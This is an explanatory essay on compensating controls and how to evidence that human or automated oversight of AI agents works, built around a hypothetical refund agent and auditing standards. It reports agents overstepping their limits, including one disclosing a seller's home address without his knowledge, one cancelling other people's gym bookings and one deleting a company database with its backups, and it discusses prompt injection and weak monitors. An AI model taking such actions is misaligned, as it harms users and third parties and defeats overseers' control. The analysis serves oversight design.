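# Compensating controls and evidence that oversight of AI agents works

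## Controls, oversight and what auditors count as evidence

A compensating control is a safeguard that an organisation relies on because the safeguard meant for a given risk is missing, weak or unproven. The term comes from auditing, where a control is any rule, check or technical limit that helps limit a risk. For example, good practice is for one person to prepare payments and another to approve them. A small firm with a single bookkeeper may have nobody to spare for this, so the owner reads through the bank statement every month instead. Splitting the two jobs would be the primary control, which addresses the risk directly, and the owner's monthly reading is the compensating control.

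An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or making payments, instead of only giving answers. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pulls accounting data, runs reconciliations, assigns follow-up work and compiles the results with little human input. COSO, a committee sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, advises companies to treat the output of generative AI as a claim that needs validation, because the output is probabilistic and can be confidently wrong. That advice is easy to follow when the output is a draft, but when the output is a payment, validation has to happen before the money leaves or soon enough afterwards to get it back.

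Oversight means watching what an AI agent does and intervening when needed. The overseer may be a person (a reviewer) or a program (a monitor). COSO suggests that AI can also help with the checking, for instance by comparing the outputs of several independent models to expose inconsistency or drift.

Controls also differ in when they act. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow standards set by a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its standard on internal control over financial reporting, *AS 2201*, distinguishes preventive controls, which stop an error or fraud from happening, from detective controls, which find one that has already happened. For example, requiring approval before a payment is a preventive control, while reviewing the payment log the next morning is a detective control.

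### A refund agent and its reviewer

In a hypothetical case, an online shop lets an AI agent handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and pays the refund. It makes 1,000 refunds a day, worth $75,000 in total. A human reviewer must approve any refund above $200 before the agent pays it.

| | Refunds a day | Average | Value a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $200, no approval needed | 900 | $50 | $45,000 |
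| Above $200, reviewer must approve | 100 | $300 | $30,000 |
| All refunds | 1,000 | $75 | $75,000 |

The reviewer therefore sees a tenth of the refunds, which make up two fifths of the money refunded. Her job is to refuse improper refunds, such as one for goods the customer never sent back, or one the agent issued because the customer's message contained text written to manipulate the agent (prompt injection). Her catch rate is the share of improper refunds she stops.

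Nobody at the shop knows that rate. The system records every approval, and no large fraud has come to light. But nobody can show whether she catches improper refunds or misses them, because a careless reviewer could have left the same record as an excellent one.

### What makes oversight effective

To say that the reviewer "works", we need to know what working would mean. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the purpose of oversight, which it takes to be reducing risk, and defines a human overseer as effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

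- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this condition, and so does a workplace that ignores her decisions by default. Sterz and colleagues call such choices pseudo-options. The shop's "reject" button would be one if the payment went out anyway after half an hour.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Her knowledge need not be perfect. A reviewer who sees only the agent's own summary of a claim, and never the order history, may still have too little of it.
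- Self-control: she can settle on any of the courses open to her and carry it through, which includes keeping her attention on the job. The paper's example is a person who watches over a fleet of autonomous vehicles, in a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. The hundredth refund of the day, after ninety-nine that were in order, is not so far from that.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to the interests of users and others. Conflicting roles can spoil this. If the shop pays its reviewer a bonus for satisfied customers, every refusal costs her money.

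Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because they think it makes the other conditions more likely to be met, since a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They keep words like "sufficient" and "fitting" vague on purpose, because overseeing a factory robot requires different amounts of power and knowledge than overseeing a university admissions tool. How much is enough in a given setting remains an open question.

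A system's good record can make its overseer less attentive. When an automated system is nearly always right, it is rational for the person monitoring it to turn to other tasks, and after a long period without problems this habit can become what psychologists call learned carelessness. Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions may make them pay closer attention, but if they must file a report each time they overrule the agent, they may let doubtful cases through to avoid the paperwork.

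In the summer of 2025, a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, adopted the four conditions. Several of the people who had drawn them up took part, so the seminar's agreement is not independent confirmation. Its report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, defines human oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them to reduce risks sufficiently. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also takes up the conditions and links them to how an overseer's job is designed, but concedes that good job design may not stop someone with ill intentions.

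Langer and colleagues report that a working group at the seminar distinguished oversight from the training, technical design and organisational conditions that make effective oversight possible. This matters for audits because a certificate showing that the refund reviewer completed a course is evidence of training, not of oversight. The group also saw human oversight as the last layer of protection and as highly interdependent with the other safeguards, which is one reason it is hard to judge on its own.

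A fuller framework grew out of the same seminar. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate a task layer, where the AI system and its users do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene in it. They divide the oversight layer further:

- In real-time oversight, someone corrects or halts single outputs before they do harm. The refund reviewer belongs here.
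- In systemic oversight, someone studies performance in the aggregate and changes the system. At the shop this might be an engineer who goes through a month of refunds and tightens the agent's instructions.
- In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties.

One person may fill several of these roles. Dividing them among more people has a drawback. When the researchers applied their framework to a hiring case, they found that two formally appointed overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other.

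Gaube and colleagues also break monitoring and intervention into parts that an auditor can check separately. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervention succeeds only if she is able to act and a feasible action would address the risk at that moment. The breakdown is useful because the fix depends on which part failed. For example, if the sign of a fraudulent claim is in a database that the reviewer cannot open, more training will not help her.

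Sterz and colleagues describe the position that an overseer has to be in, whereas Gaube and colleagues assess effectiveness by the reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. An overseer can appear to meet the first standard and still fail the second. A manager might tick off all four conditions for the refund reviewer, who has a working button, the order history, reasonable hours and no bonus, yet the reviewer might still approve most of the improper refunds. A defender of the four conditions could answer that she lacked sufficient knowledge in those cases, and by the definition that would be right. But then nobody can confirm the conditions from her equipment and contract without also examining her decisions. Gaube and colleagues warn that the mere presence of overseers does not guarantee any reduction in risk and may create an illusion of control.

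All of this concerns people, but power and access apply almost unchanged to an automated monitor. A program that only writes to a log cannot stop a payment, and one that never receives the order history cannot check a claim against it. Self-control and intentions do not apply to a program, and their nearest equivalents are whether it runs on every action it is supposed to cover and whether its rules or instructions fit the risk.

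### Design and operation

Auditors distinguish between a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness. The design is effective if the control would meet its aim when carried out as prescribed by competent people with the necessary authority. The operation is effective if the control runs as designed and the person performing it has that authority and competence. Both definitions come from the PCAOB, which wrote them for financial reporting, where controls are meant to prevent misstatements in the accounts. They apply to AI agents by analogy, with a harmful action in place of the misstatement. The analogy holds up well because the distinction does not depend on accounting.

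At the shop, a $200 threshold would be flawed in design if the agent could avoid review by paying a $600 claim in four parts of $150. Even the most careful reviewer would never see those payments. The control would be flawed in operation if the rule were sound but the reviewer cleared all hundred requests in the last ten minutes of her shift.

PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) lists what an auditor should understand about the design of a control that consists of one person reviewing something, including the criteria the reviewer uses to pick items to investigate, the steps she takes to resolve them, her competence and authority, how often she does the review, and the information she uses. Most of this applies directly to the refund reviewer. An auditor can ask her what makes her suspicious of a claim, where she looks next, and whether she has the five hours needed to review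 a hundred approvals at three minutes each.

Authority and competence in the audit definition correspond roughly to causal power and epistemic access. The definition has no direct counterpart for self-control or fitting intentions, and covers them only by requiring that the control run as designed. A reviewer who is qualified and authorised but bored can therefore seem adequate until someone examines what she does. The PCAOB acknowledges the general problem that internal control depends on human diligence, and that people have lapses of judgement, collude or override the rules.

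### Four kinds of test

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test that an auditor can use to check whether the reviewer's control operates. From the least evidence ordinarily produced to the most, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance. The PCAOB's general standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, defines each.

Inquiry means asking people who know the process. For example, the auditor interviews the refund reviewer and her supervisor about how they handle a suspicious claim. Their answers may be honest and detailed, and they help the auditor see where the process could fail, but the reviewer can't report problems she didn't notice. Under both standards, inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective. The one exception is that inquiry alone might be enough to update the result of a test from earlier in the year, if the risk of a change since then is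 low.

In observation, the auditor sits next to the reviewer for an afternoon and watches her open order histories, compare dates and refuse a claim. This is better evidence than her own account, but PCAOB points out that it covers only the time of the visit and that people may work differently when someone is watching. The second limit is serious for an overseer whose main weakness is fading attention, because the auditor's presence helps keep her alert.

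Inspection means examining records. The auditor draws a sample of refunds above $200 and checks that each has an approval with a name and a time. Records cover the whole year, and if the system protects them from changes, nobody can improve them afterward for the auditor. How much they prove depends on what they contain. A signature shows that somebody signed, but in the 2013 alert the PCAOB held that checking for the sign-off on a review gives "little or no evidence by itself" that the review is effective. A record of which documents the reviewer opened and why she refused particular claims would be stronger evidence.

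Re-performance means the auditor carries out the control independently. She takes, say, 60 refunds that the reviewer has already decided, works through the same order histories by the same criteria, and compares her decisions with the originals. This tests whether the reviewer's decisions were sound, which the other tests do only in part. If she finds improper refunds among those the reviewer approved, she has direct evidence that the reviewer missed them.

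Re-performance may not show how well a reviewer catches harmful cases when those cases are rare. Suppose one in 200 of the refunds above $200 is improper. A random sample of 60 then has about a 74% chance of containing none (0.995^60). In that case, the auditor would agree with every approval but would learn only that the reviewer approves proper refunds, which is also true of a reviewer who approves everything. To measure the catch rate, the share of improper refunds the reviewer stops, the auditor needs improper refunds in the sample and may have to plant them if real ones are scarce.

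The ranking reflects the evidence each kind of test ordinarily yields. Under PCAOB's rule on sufficiency, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality, so ten interviews cannot replace one re-performance. The amount of evidence an auditor needs also rises with the risk. PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. However, a single miss does not prove that a control is ineffective, because an effective control can still have some deviations.

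The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control directly. They can't infer that it works because other checks found no errors, so the shop's clean history isn't enough evidence either. A year in which checks found no errors can inform the auditor's view of the risk, and so how much testing to do.

### What management offers instead

The shop's management has no direct test of the reviewer to show, but it points to two other safeguards. Every week the finance team reconciles the refunds paid with the refunds it expected and flags any deviation above $20,000. The payment system also has a hard cap that stops the agent from paying out any more once refunds reach $90,000 in a day. On an ordinary day refunds total $75,000, so the cap has no effect.

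The reconciliation is a real detective control and the cap is a real preventive one, and an engineer could find out in an afternoon whether the cap holds. Auditors give credit for compensating controls if they are precise enough to catch an error of the size that matters. With both in place, the shop may well face less risk than it would with the reviewer alone. But the auditor had asked about the reviewer, and a compensating control may lower the risk without showing whether the reviewer works.

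## What a compensating control must do to count

The auditor has to decide whether the shop's weekly reconciliation and daily cap make up for a reviewer who may be missing improper refunds. Financial auditors, payment-card assessors, US federal agencies and bank supervisors make the same decision about other safeguards, and each group uses written conditions. Most of these conditions also apply to AI agents, though none were written for them.

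### Precision in financial audits

An auditor of a listed company looks for material weaknesses, which are gaps in control that could reasonably allow an error large enough to matter to investors. When she finds a faulty control, the PCAOB requires her to judge the severity of the fault by how likely the company's controls are to miss an error and how large that error could be. The severity doesn't depend on whether an error has occurred. A compensating control can reduce the severity if it is precise enough to prevent or detect an error of material size.

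A control's precision is roughly the smallest error it reliably catches. The PCAOB applies this idea to company-wide controls. For example, a head-office check on branch figures may let the auditor test less at the branches because it can show when a branch's control has broken down. The same check may still not be precise enough to address the risk by itself. If a company-wide control is that precise, the auditor need not test any other control over that risk.

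The shop's reconciliation is too coarse to catch small losses. If the reviewer lets through two improper $300 refunds a day, the shop loses $3,000 in a five-day week, which is well below the $20,000 threshold. Improper refunds of that size would trip the threshold on their own only if the reviewer let through at least 67 a week, more than one in eight of all the refunds the reviewer sees.

Small leaks also add up. At $3,000 a week, the shop loses $156,000 a year, and a leak just under the $20,000 weekly threshold would cost it over $1 million a year without triggering an alarm. An auditor who worries about losses of $100,000 a year therefore can't rely on that threshold, even though it is the smaller number.

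Lowering the threshold has limited value because refunds vary by chance. Suppose the finance team uses past sales to estimate that an ordinary week will bring 4,500 small refunds averaging $50 and 500 large ones averaging $300. If customers ask for refunds independently of one another, the standard deviation of the weekly total is at least √(4,500 × 50² + 500 × 300²), or $7,500. The $3,000 leak is well within that variation. A $3,000 threshold would set off an alarm in about one week in three even with no improper refunds, and the finance team would soon stop investigating the alarms.

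If the warehouse logs every parcel that comes back, a better check would be for a clerk to match each refund above $200 to a returned parcel. This would expose even one $300 refund for which no parcel came back, but it would miss a customer who returned a box of stones instead of the goods.

The daily cap is coarse in the same way. On an ordinary day it leaves $15,000 of room, enough for 50 improper refunds of $300. But if the agent malfunctions and starts refunding everyone who writes in, the cap limits the day's total to $90,000, whatever the reviewer does. Whether the cap counts as a compensating control depends on which of these risks the auditor is asking about.

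Whether a control is precise enough also depends on what size of loss matters. The shop refunds about $19.5 million a year, and an auditor of its accounts might decide that an error of $156,000, or 0.8%, is immaterial. But management employs the reviewer to stop individual improper refunds, and by that standard the reconciliation is far too imprecise. Other agents can do damage that hardly shows in the accounts, such as disclosing a patient's records. In such cases the organisation has to decide for itself what size of harm matters before anyone can judge whether a control is precise enough.

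### Constraint and rigour in payment-card security

Businesses that handle card data follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which has the most detailed test for compensating controls among the four fields. An organisation may use a compensating control only if a legitimate and documented technical or business constraint keeps it from meeting a requirement as written. *All About INFI*, a presentation for assessors by O'Connor and Bloomfield of the council's staff, rules out business convenience and poor planning as reasons.

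An organisation that could meet the requirement but prefers another way must use a separate procedure, the customized approach. It must test its own control, prove that the control is effective and hand over the evidence. If this approach fails, the organisation may not use a compensating control instead.

Once the constraint is established, the PCI Security Standards Council requires the substitute to:

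- meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement;
- give a similar level of defence against the same risk;
- go "above and beyond" the other requirements in the standard;
- deal with any additional risk that comes from not meeting the original requirement;
- cover the present and the future, since it cannot make up for a task that someone failed to do in the past.

The council illustrates "above and beyond" with a company that sends administrators' passwords over its network unencrypted. Complex passwords and account lockouts after repeated failed logins don't compensate for this, because the standard already requires both and a complex password is as easy to read off the network as a simple one. In the council's positive example, a system has a security flaw for which the vendor has no update yet. The company can address that weakness directly by isolating that part of its network,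 admitting only the devices that need access, and monitoring all traffic to the system for intrusions.

The same reasoning is a problem for the refund shop. If it had its cap and its reconciliation before anyone doubted the reviewer, it was already counting on both. Losing confidence in the reviewer leaves the shop with less protection than it had assumed, and the cap and reconciliation do not make up the difference. The rule about the past also applies, because a parcel check that starts in June does nothing about refunds the reviewer let through in March.

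The organisation must also record how it validated and tested the compensating control and how it will maintain it. An assessor then evaluates the control thoroughly at each annual assessment, because a control that works in one environment may fail in another. The assessor must not have helped to design the control. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* repeats this requirement and adds that an assessor may be unable to validate a control if its documentation is incomplete.

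Another part of the card standard has a good model for such a test. Some organisations have to search their systems for stray card numbers, and the PCI Security Standards Council suggests checking the search method by placing test card numbers on the systems to see whether it finds them. The shop could test its reconciliation similarly. Someone outside the finance team would add a fictitious $25,000 to one week's refund total, and the auditor would check whether anybody asks about it.

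### Comparable protection in federal systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security and privacy controls and several baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems of different sensitivity. US federal agencies must use them, and other organisations may. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* allows a compensating control where an organisation has to leave out a baseline control but still needs the protection. One or more substitute controls should together give "equivalent or comparable protection".

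NIST accepts more reasons for using a substitute control than the card council does. An organisation may use one if the original control is technically infeasible, is not cost-effective, or would interfere with the organisation's work. Cost is probably the first reason the shop would give for never having tested its reviewer. But NIST adds that compensating controls are not a way to avoid complying with requirements.

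An organisation that wants to use a compensating control should look for one in NIST's catalogue before turning to other sources. It has to explain how the substitute satisfies the requirement and why the organisation could not implement the original control. It also has to assess and accept the risks that come with the substitute. The responsible officials approve the reasoning as part of the system's security plan.

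Accepting the risk requires a named person to acknowledge the gap. At the shop, a manager would have to sign a statement that nobody knows what share of improper refunds the reviewer stops, and that the other safeguards could miss nearly $20,000 a week. Some managers would pay for a test rather than sign it.

### Bank models without full validation

Bank supervision is the closest parallel to the shop's problem, because there, too, the missing piece is often evidence. Banks use models, such as a formula that estimates how many borrowers will default, and validate them by checking that they perform as expected. Sometimes banks can't do this properly because, for instance, a model covers rare losses and there may be too few of them to check it against.

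The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, covered this case. When a lack of data or observable prices limited validation, the bank was to pay even more attention to the model's limitations and keep senior management fully informed of them. Management was then to take suitable steps, such as adjusting the model's output, restricting its use, relying on other models or approaches, "or other compensating controls". The Federal Reserve also valued validation in quiet times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. The shop's year without a large fraud is such a time.

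In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced that guidance. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, validation generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank may need to start earlier, for example because of an urgent business need. The bank should then consider the model's limitations more closely, tell the relevant people about them, and choose appropriate controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

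In 2011 the regulators had in mind a bank that could not fully validate its model, perhaps ever, while the 2026 passage is about a bank that has not finished yet. The shop is like the second bank, since nothing prevents it from testing its reviewer. It can reasonably ask for time, but it can't claim that the evidence is impossible to get.

Regulators expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices. They excluded generative and agentic AI from its scope as "novel and rapidly evolving", so anyone who applies it to an AI agent is arguing by analogy. Each bank is left to choose suitable controls for such systems through its own risk management.

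The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, announced that the three agencies would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Eight weeks later, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* mentioned the plan but did not say the request had been published. It is unclear whether it has been published since.

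The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its own examiners, which creates no new requirements for banks. The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of a failure, so a simple agent with authority to start payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. According to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC also recognises that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes with updates or prompts. A single validation may not be enough for compensating controls built around such a system either.

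### Conditions for an AI agent

The four fields differ most in the reasons they accept and in how strong the substitute has to be.

| | Financial audit | Payment cards | Federal systems | Bank models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted reason | No particular reason required | Legitimate, documented constraint | Infeasible, too costly or harmful to the organisation's work | Validation limited (2011) or unfinished (2026) |
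| Required strength | Precise enough to catch a material error | Same intent and rigour, similar defence | Equivalent or comparable protection | Suitable to the model's limitations |
| Remaining risk | Auditor judges how severe the gap is | Substitute must deal with the added risk | Organisation assesses and accepts it | Management or others concerned know the limitations |
| Checks on the substitute | Auditor evaluates its effect | Assessor reviews it every year | Officials approve the plan | Bank keeps monitoring the model |

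No field applies every condition below, but together they make a workable list for an organisation whose oversight of an agent is unproven.

1. *The organisation has a documented reason for the gap.* The shop has never tested its reviewer, and so far it has offered no reason. A plan to test her by a given date would be a reasonable answer.
2. *The substitute acts on the same risk.* The reconciliation and the cap both concern money that the agent pays out, so they pass in a general way. A course on responsible AI for the finance team would not.
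3. *The substitute is precise enough.* Both controls fail for improper refunds of $300 at a rate of two a day. The cap passes for a runaway agent, and the reconciliation would at least reveal a large surge by the end of the week.
4. *The substitute adds protection.* If the shop had both controls all along, it needs something new, such as the parcel check.
5. *Someone with authority knows what risk remains and accepts it.* At the shop, nobody has done this yet.
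6. *Someone tests the substitute itself and keeps testing it.* An engineer can try to push refunds past the cap in a copy of the payment system, and the fictitious $25,000 would test the reconciliation. Both tests need repeating when the agent, the payment system or the staff change.

By this list, the auditor can credit the shop with protection against a sudden, large failure, but not against losses that build up slowly, which is the risk the reviewer was meant to address. If the shop added the parcel check and held each refund above $200 until the parcel arrived, it would have a much better claim to that credit, at least for goods that customers never sent back.

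People will argue most about the third condition, because "similar", "comparable" and "appropriate" are vague and an organisation that wants to launch its agent will interpret them loosely. PCAOB's test is stricter because it depends on whether the control would catch an error of a particular size. It seems sensible to use that test even where the harm isn't financial. For example, a hospital that lets an agent send letters to patients could decide that one letter to the wrong patient is too many. A monthly count of complaints would then fail the test, even if it were kept carefully.

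### Why allow compensating controls at all

Some of the evidence that oversight works comes only from use. A stricter rule that kept every agent switched off until the organisation had proved its oversight worked would be safe, but it would prevent the organisation from gathering that evidence. The shop can test its reviewer on invented refund claims before launch, but it can't learn how she copes with the hundredth real claim of the day, or what kinds of improper claims its customers make. Bank regulators accepted a similar argument when they allowed for models that lacked the data for full validation.

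Restricting the agent's use makes this affordable. Suppose the shop gives the agent only a tenth of its refunds, about $7,500 a day, and sets a daily cap of $9,000. The agent can then pay out at most $45,000 in a five-day week, including proper refunds, while the shop tests the reviewer. The smaller cap doesn't catch individual improper refunds, but it reduces the most they can cost in total. Management can decide whether the evidence from the test is worth risking that amount.

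The FDIC is looking for a way to recognise such arrangements. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the agency has asked the public how its examiners can tell poorly managed technology from "appropriately controlled experimentation". This request concerns the FDIC's own IT examinations and is separate from the joint request that the three agencies promised in April. A written reason, a tested cap, and a deadline for finishing the test of the reviewer would help examiners tell the difference.

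Small organisations may have no choice but to use compensating controls. The firm with a single bookkeeper can't split her job in two, and the PCAOB acknowledges that smaller companies with few accounting staff may meet their aims through alternative controls. The standard is no lower for them, because the auditor still has to evaluate whether those controls are effective. The owner's review of the bank statement may work quite well. If she knows every supplier and checks every line, her review is precise to a single payment, which is more precise than the shop's reconciliation. However, she may find a fraudulent payment a month after the money has gone.

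For small organisations that cannot separate duties, NIST suggests more frequent audits, training for particular roles or stronger screening of staff. Audits can find errors after they happen. Training and screening only reduce the chance of errors or fraud, so either one alone seems less likely to give comparable protection. Screening also has no obvious equivalent for an AI agent. An organisation can test a model before using it, but a model that passes could still be manipulated by a message it receives later.

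Management can also argue that it is enough for the shop to be safe overall, even if some controls don't work. Auditors partly agree. The PCAOB asks for an opinion on a company's internal control as a whole and does not require the auditor to test redundant controls, unless redundancy is itself the aim. NIST also notes that one control may fail without reducing the organisation's overall protection. So if the parcel check and the cap covered every risk the reviewer is there for, the auditor could leave her untested, and the shop might not need her. At present they don't, because only the reviewer could catch a customer who sends back a box of stones.

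The usual danger is that an interim arrangement becomes permanent. NIST notes that some compensating controls may be temporary, until the organisation updates its system, and SR 26-2 allows for use before validation is complete, but neither sets a deadline. The shop has to set its own and decide in advance what happens if it misses the deadline. For example, it could lower the cap by a third each month until someone has tested the reviewer, which would give the people who want the agent to do more a reason to arrange the test.

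## Why a compensating control does not show that oversight works

The auditor asked whether the reviewer catches improper refunds. The shop's management pointed to the cap and the reconciliation, which show only how much the shop could still lose.

### Acceptable risk and proven oversight

Residual risk is acceptable when the harm that remains with all the safeguards in place is small enough to tolerate. Judging whether the overseer catches what she should requires knowing how much more harm there would be without her. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by this reduction in harm, which nobody can calculate from the remaining harm alone. For example, a shop with honest customers and a useless reviewer may lose less than a shop with fraudulent customers and an excellent reviewer.

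The shop can learn little about its reviewer from this evidence. Suppose again that two improper $300 refunds reach her each day. A perfect reviewer stops both, while a useless one approves them and costs the shop $3,000 a week. If weekly refunds follow a normal distribution with the standard deviation of $7,500 estimated earlier, they are no more than $20,000 above the expected total, and so raise no alarm, in 99.6% of weeks with the perfect reviewer and 98.8% with the useless one. The chance of a year without an alarm is 82% with the perfect reviewer and 54% with the useless one.

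An auditor who first thought the two reviewers equally likely would, after a quiet year, put the chance of a perfect reviewer at 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.54), or about 60%. That is some evidence, but few people would rely on a reviewer at those odds. The cap adds almost no evidence, because ordinary refunds hardly ever come near $90,000 a day with either reviewer.

Under the PCAOB standard, a financial auditor gives separate opinions on a company's accounts and on its controls. If she finds a material weakness in the controls, she ordinarily has to give an adverse opinion on them and disclose whether this affected her opinion on the accounts. She may still conclude that the accounts are right because she has checked the figures in other ways, but that does not change her opinion on the controls.

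Proving that the reviewer works would not make the risk acceptable either. She could stop every improper refund above $200 and never see the improper $150 refunds that the agent pays out all day.

American nuclear power plants had the same problem with fire protection. Many plants wrap the cables they need for a safe shutdown in material meant to resist fire for one or three hours. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counted 125 fires at nuclear sites from 1995 to 2007, all of limited safety significance. No fire since 1975 had threatened a safe shutdown. Yet Hemyc, a common wrap, had never passed a qualifying test for either rating, and it failed the one-hour standard in tests that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began in 2001. The fire record was weak evidence that the wrap worked, because many of the fires broke out in areas that don't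 affect shutdown or while the reactor was already off.

According to GAO, the NRC later sampled the plants' compensatory measures, such as patrols, and concluded that they ensured adequate fire protection. That conclusion about acceptable risk may well have been true, but it did not establish whether the wrap would last an hour.

Evidence about oversight has to come from the overseer's performance. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes measuring whether overseers detect problems, how well and how fast they intervene, how heavy their mental workload is, and whether the system recovers. The shop could have a perfect record of reconciliations without learning any of this.

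### How substitution fails

Management might still hope that the compensating control does the reviewer's job. It can fail to do so in several ways, and more than one can apply to the same control.

A compensating control may cover a different failure from the one that oversight was meant to catch. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him online. The Los Angeles Times article *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Muse agreed to a sale and gave the buyer Robb's home address without his knowledge. The buyer turned up late at night, and Muse sent a message confirming that Robb was there. Even the strictest spending cap would not have helped, because the agent was taking money in and Robb needed a check on what it disclosed.

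A compensating control may also act too late. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other members' places, cancelled the place ahead of his, and could not undo this. A nightly log review could have found the cancellation, but only after the other member had lost the place. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, describes auditing after the event as a way to reconstruct what an agent has done. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency stops and rollbacks may also fail when an agent takes irreversible actions.

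A compensating control that depends on the same thing as the primary control may fail along with it. In nine seconds, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. Backups are a sensible safeguard against mistaken deletions, but the same command also deleted the latest ones. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the company's founder said this happened because they were in the same storage volume, and that the newest copy elsewhere was three months old. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data.

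An added control can have the same weakness as the person or program it is meant to check. If the refund shop adds a second approver who reads the same misleading summary as the first, both may approve the same improper claim. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also share its blind spots, though how often this happens has to be measured.

If nobody has tested the substitute control, it needs evidence just as the original control did. Many nuclear plants made up for deficient fire wraps with fire watches, in which workers patrol to look for fires. POGO's *NRC Fines Nuclear Power Plant for Fire Safety Violation*, from a group that monitors the US government, reports that the NRC documented numerous missed patrols and workers who slept on watch. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a company that can't show that its automated monitor works, so it asks an engineer to read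 the agent's logs. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, points out that agents can produce log data faster than any human team can meaningfully review it. To find out whether the engineer notices harmful actions, the company would have to plant some in the logs, and it could have used the same planted cases to test the monitor.

A compensating control sometimes works, but how large it needs to be depends on the reviewer's catch rate, which nobody has measured. Suppose the shop's management can tolerate $20,000 a year in improper refunds and assumes that the reviewer stops 90% of them. With the same two attempts a day, $15,600 of the $156,000 attempted each year gets past her. A clerk then checks one in ten approved refunds against the warehouse's record of returned parcels. If the clerk recovers the money from every improper refund in that sample, the annual loss falls to about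 $14,000, which management accepts.

The reviewer's assumed 90% catch rate could be badly wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's actions. Each saw one clearly dangerous command, and only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. If the refund reviewer did no better, the shop would lose about $121,000 a year, more than eight times what management expected. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated alternative, so the figure can't be applied directly to refunds. But if the reviewer's catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between 13% and 90%, management can't use it to decide how many parcels the clerk should check.

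Finally, a temporary substitute can become permanent. At one nuclear plant that GAO visited, staff had used fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals. The NRC expected prompt repairs but set no limit on how long such measures could last and had no central list of them. GAO recommended a limit. Its follow-up, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, reports that the NRC had not implemented the recommendation, although it had made progress on fire safety in other ways.

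With AI agents, a single click can create a permanent exception. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that before his keyboard sale, Robb had set a permission to "Always" but thought Muse would still ask him before accepting an offer.

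An old exception may also cover a different system from the one originally approved. Erpenbach warns in *Board Oversight of AI* that an approval can stay in force after a provider's update or a new connection to other tools changes what the system does.

### The case for hard limits

Management can make a stronger argument than those so far. It can concede that the cap is no evidence of how good the reviewer is, but argue that for some harms nobody needs to know.

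Let *c* be the reviewer's catch rate and *V* the value of the improper refunds that reach her in a day. The day's loss is (1 − *c*) × *V*, which nobody can calculate without knowing *c*. But the agent can't pay out more than $90,000 in a day, whatever *c* and *V* are, so the loss can't exceed that even if she approves everything and every refund is fraudulent.

A trading error at the bank Citigroup illustrates the argument, with a human in place of the agent. In May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion, as Global Trading's *FCA fines Citi £27.8m for systems and controls failures* reports. The trading system showed 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, FCA (2024), the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Two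 hard blocks, which the trader could not override, together stopped $248 billion of the order and would have done so whether or not the trader was paying attention.

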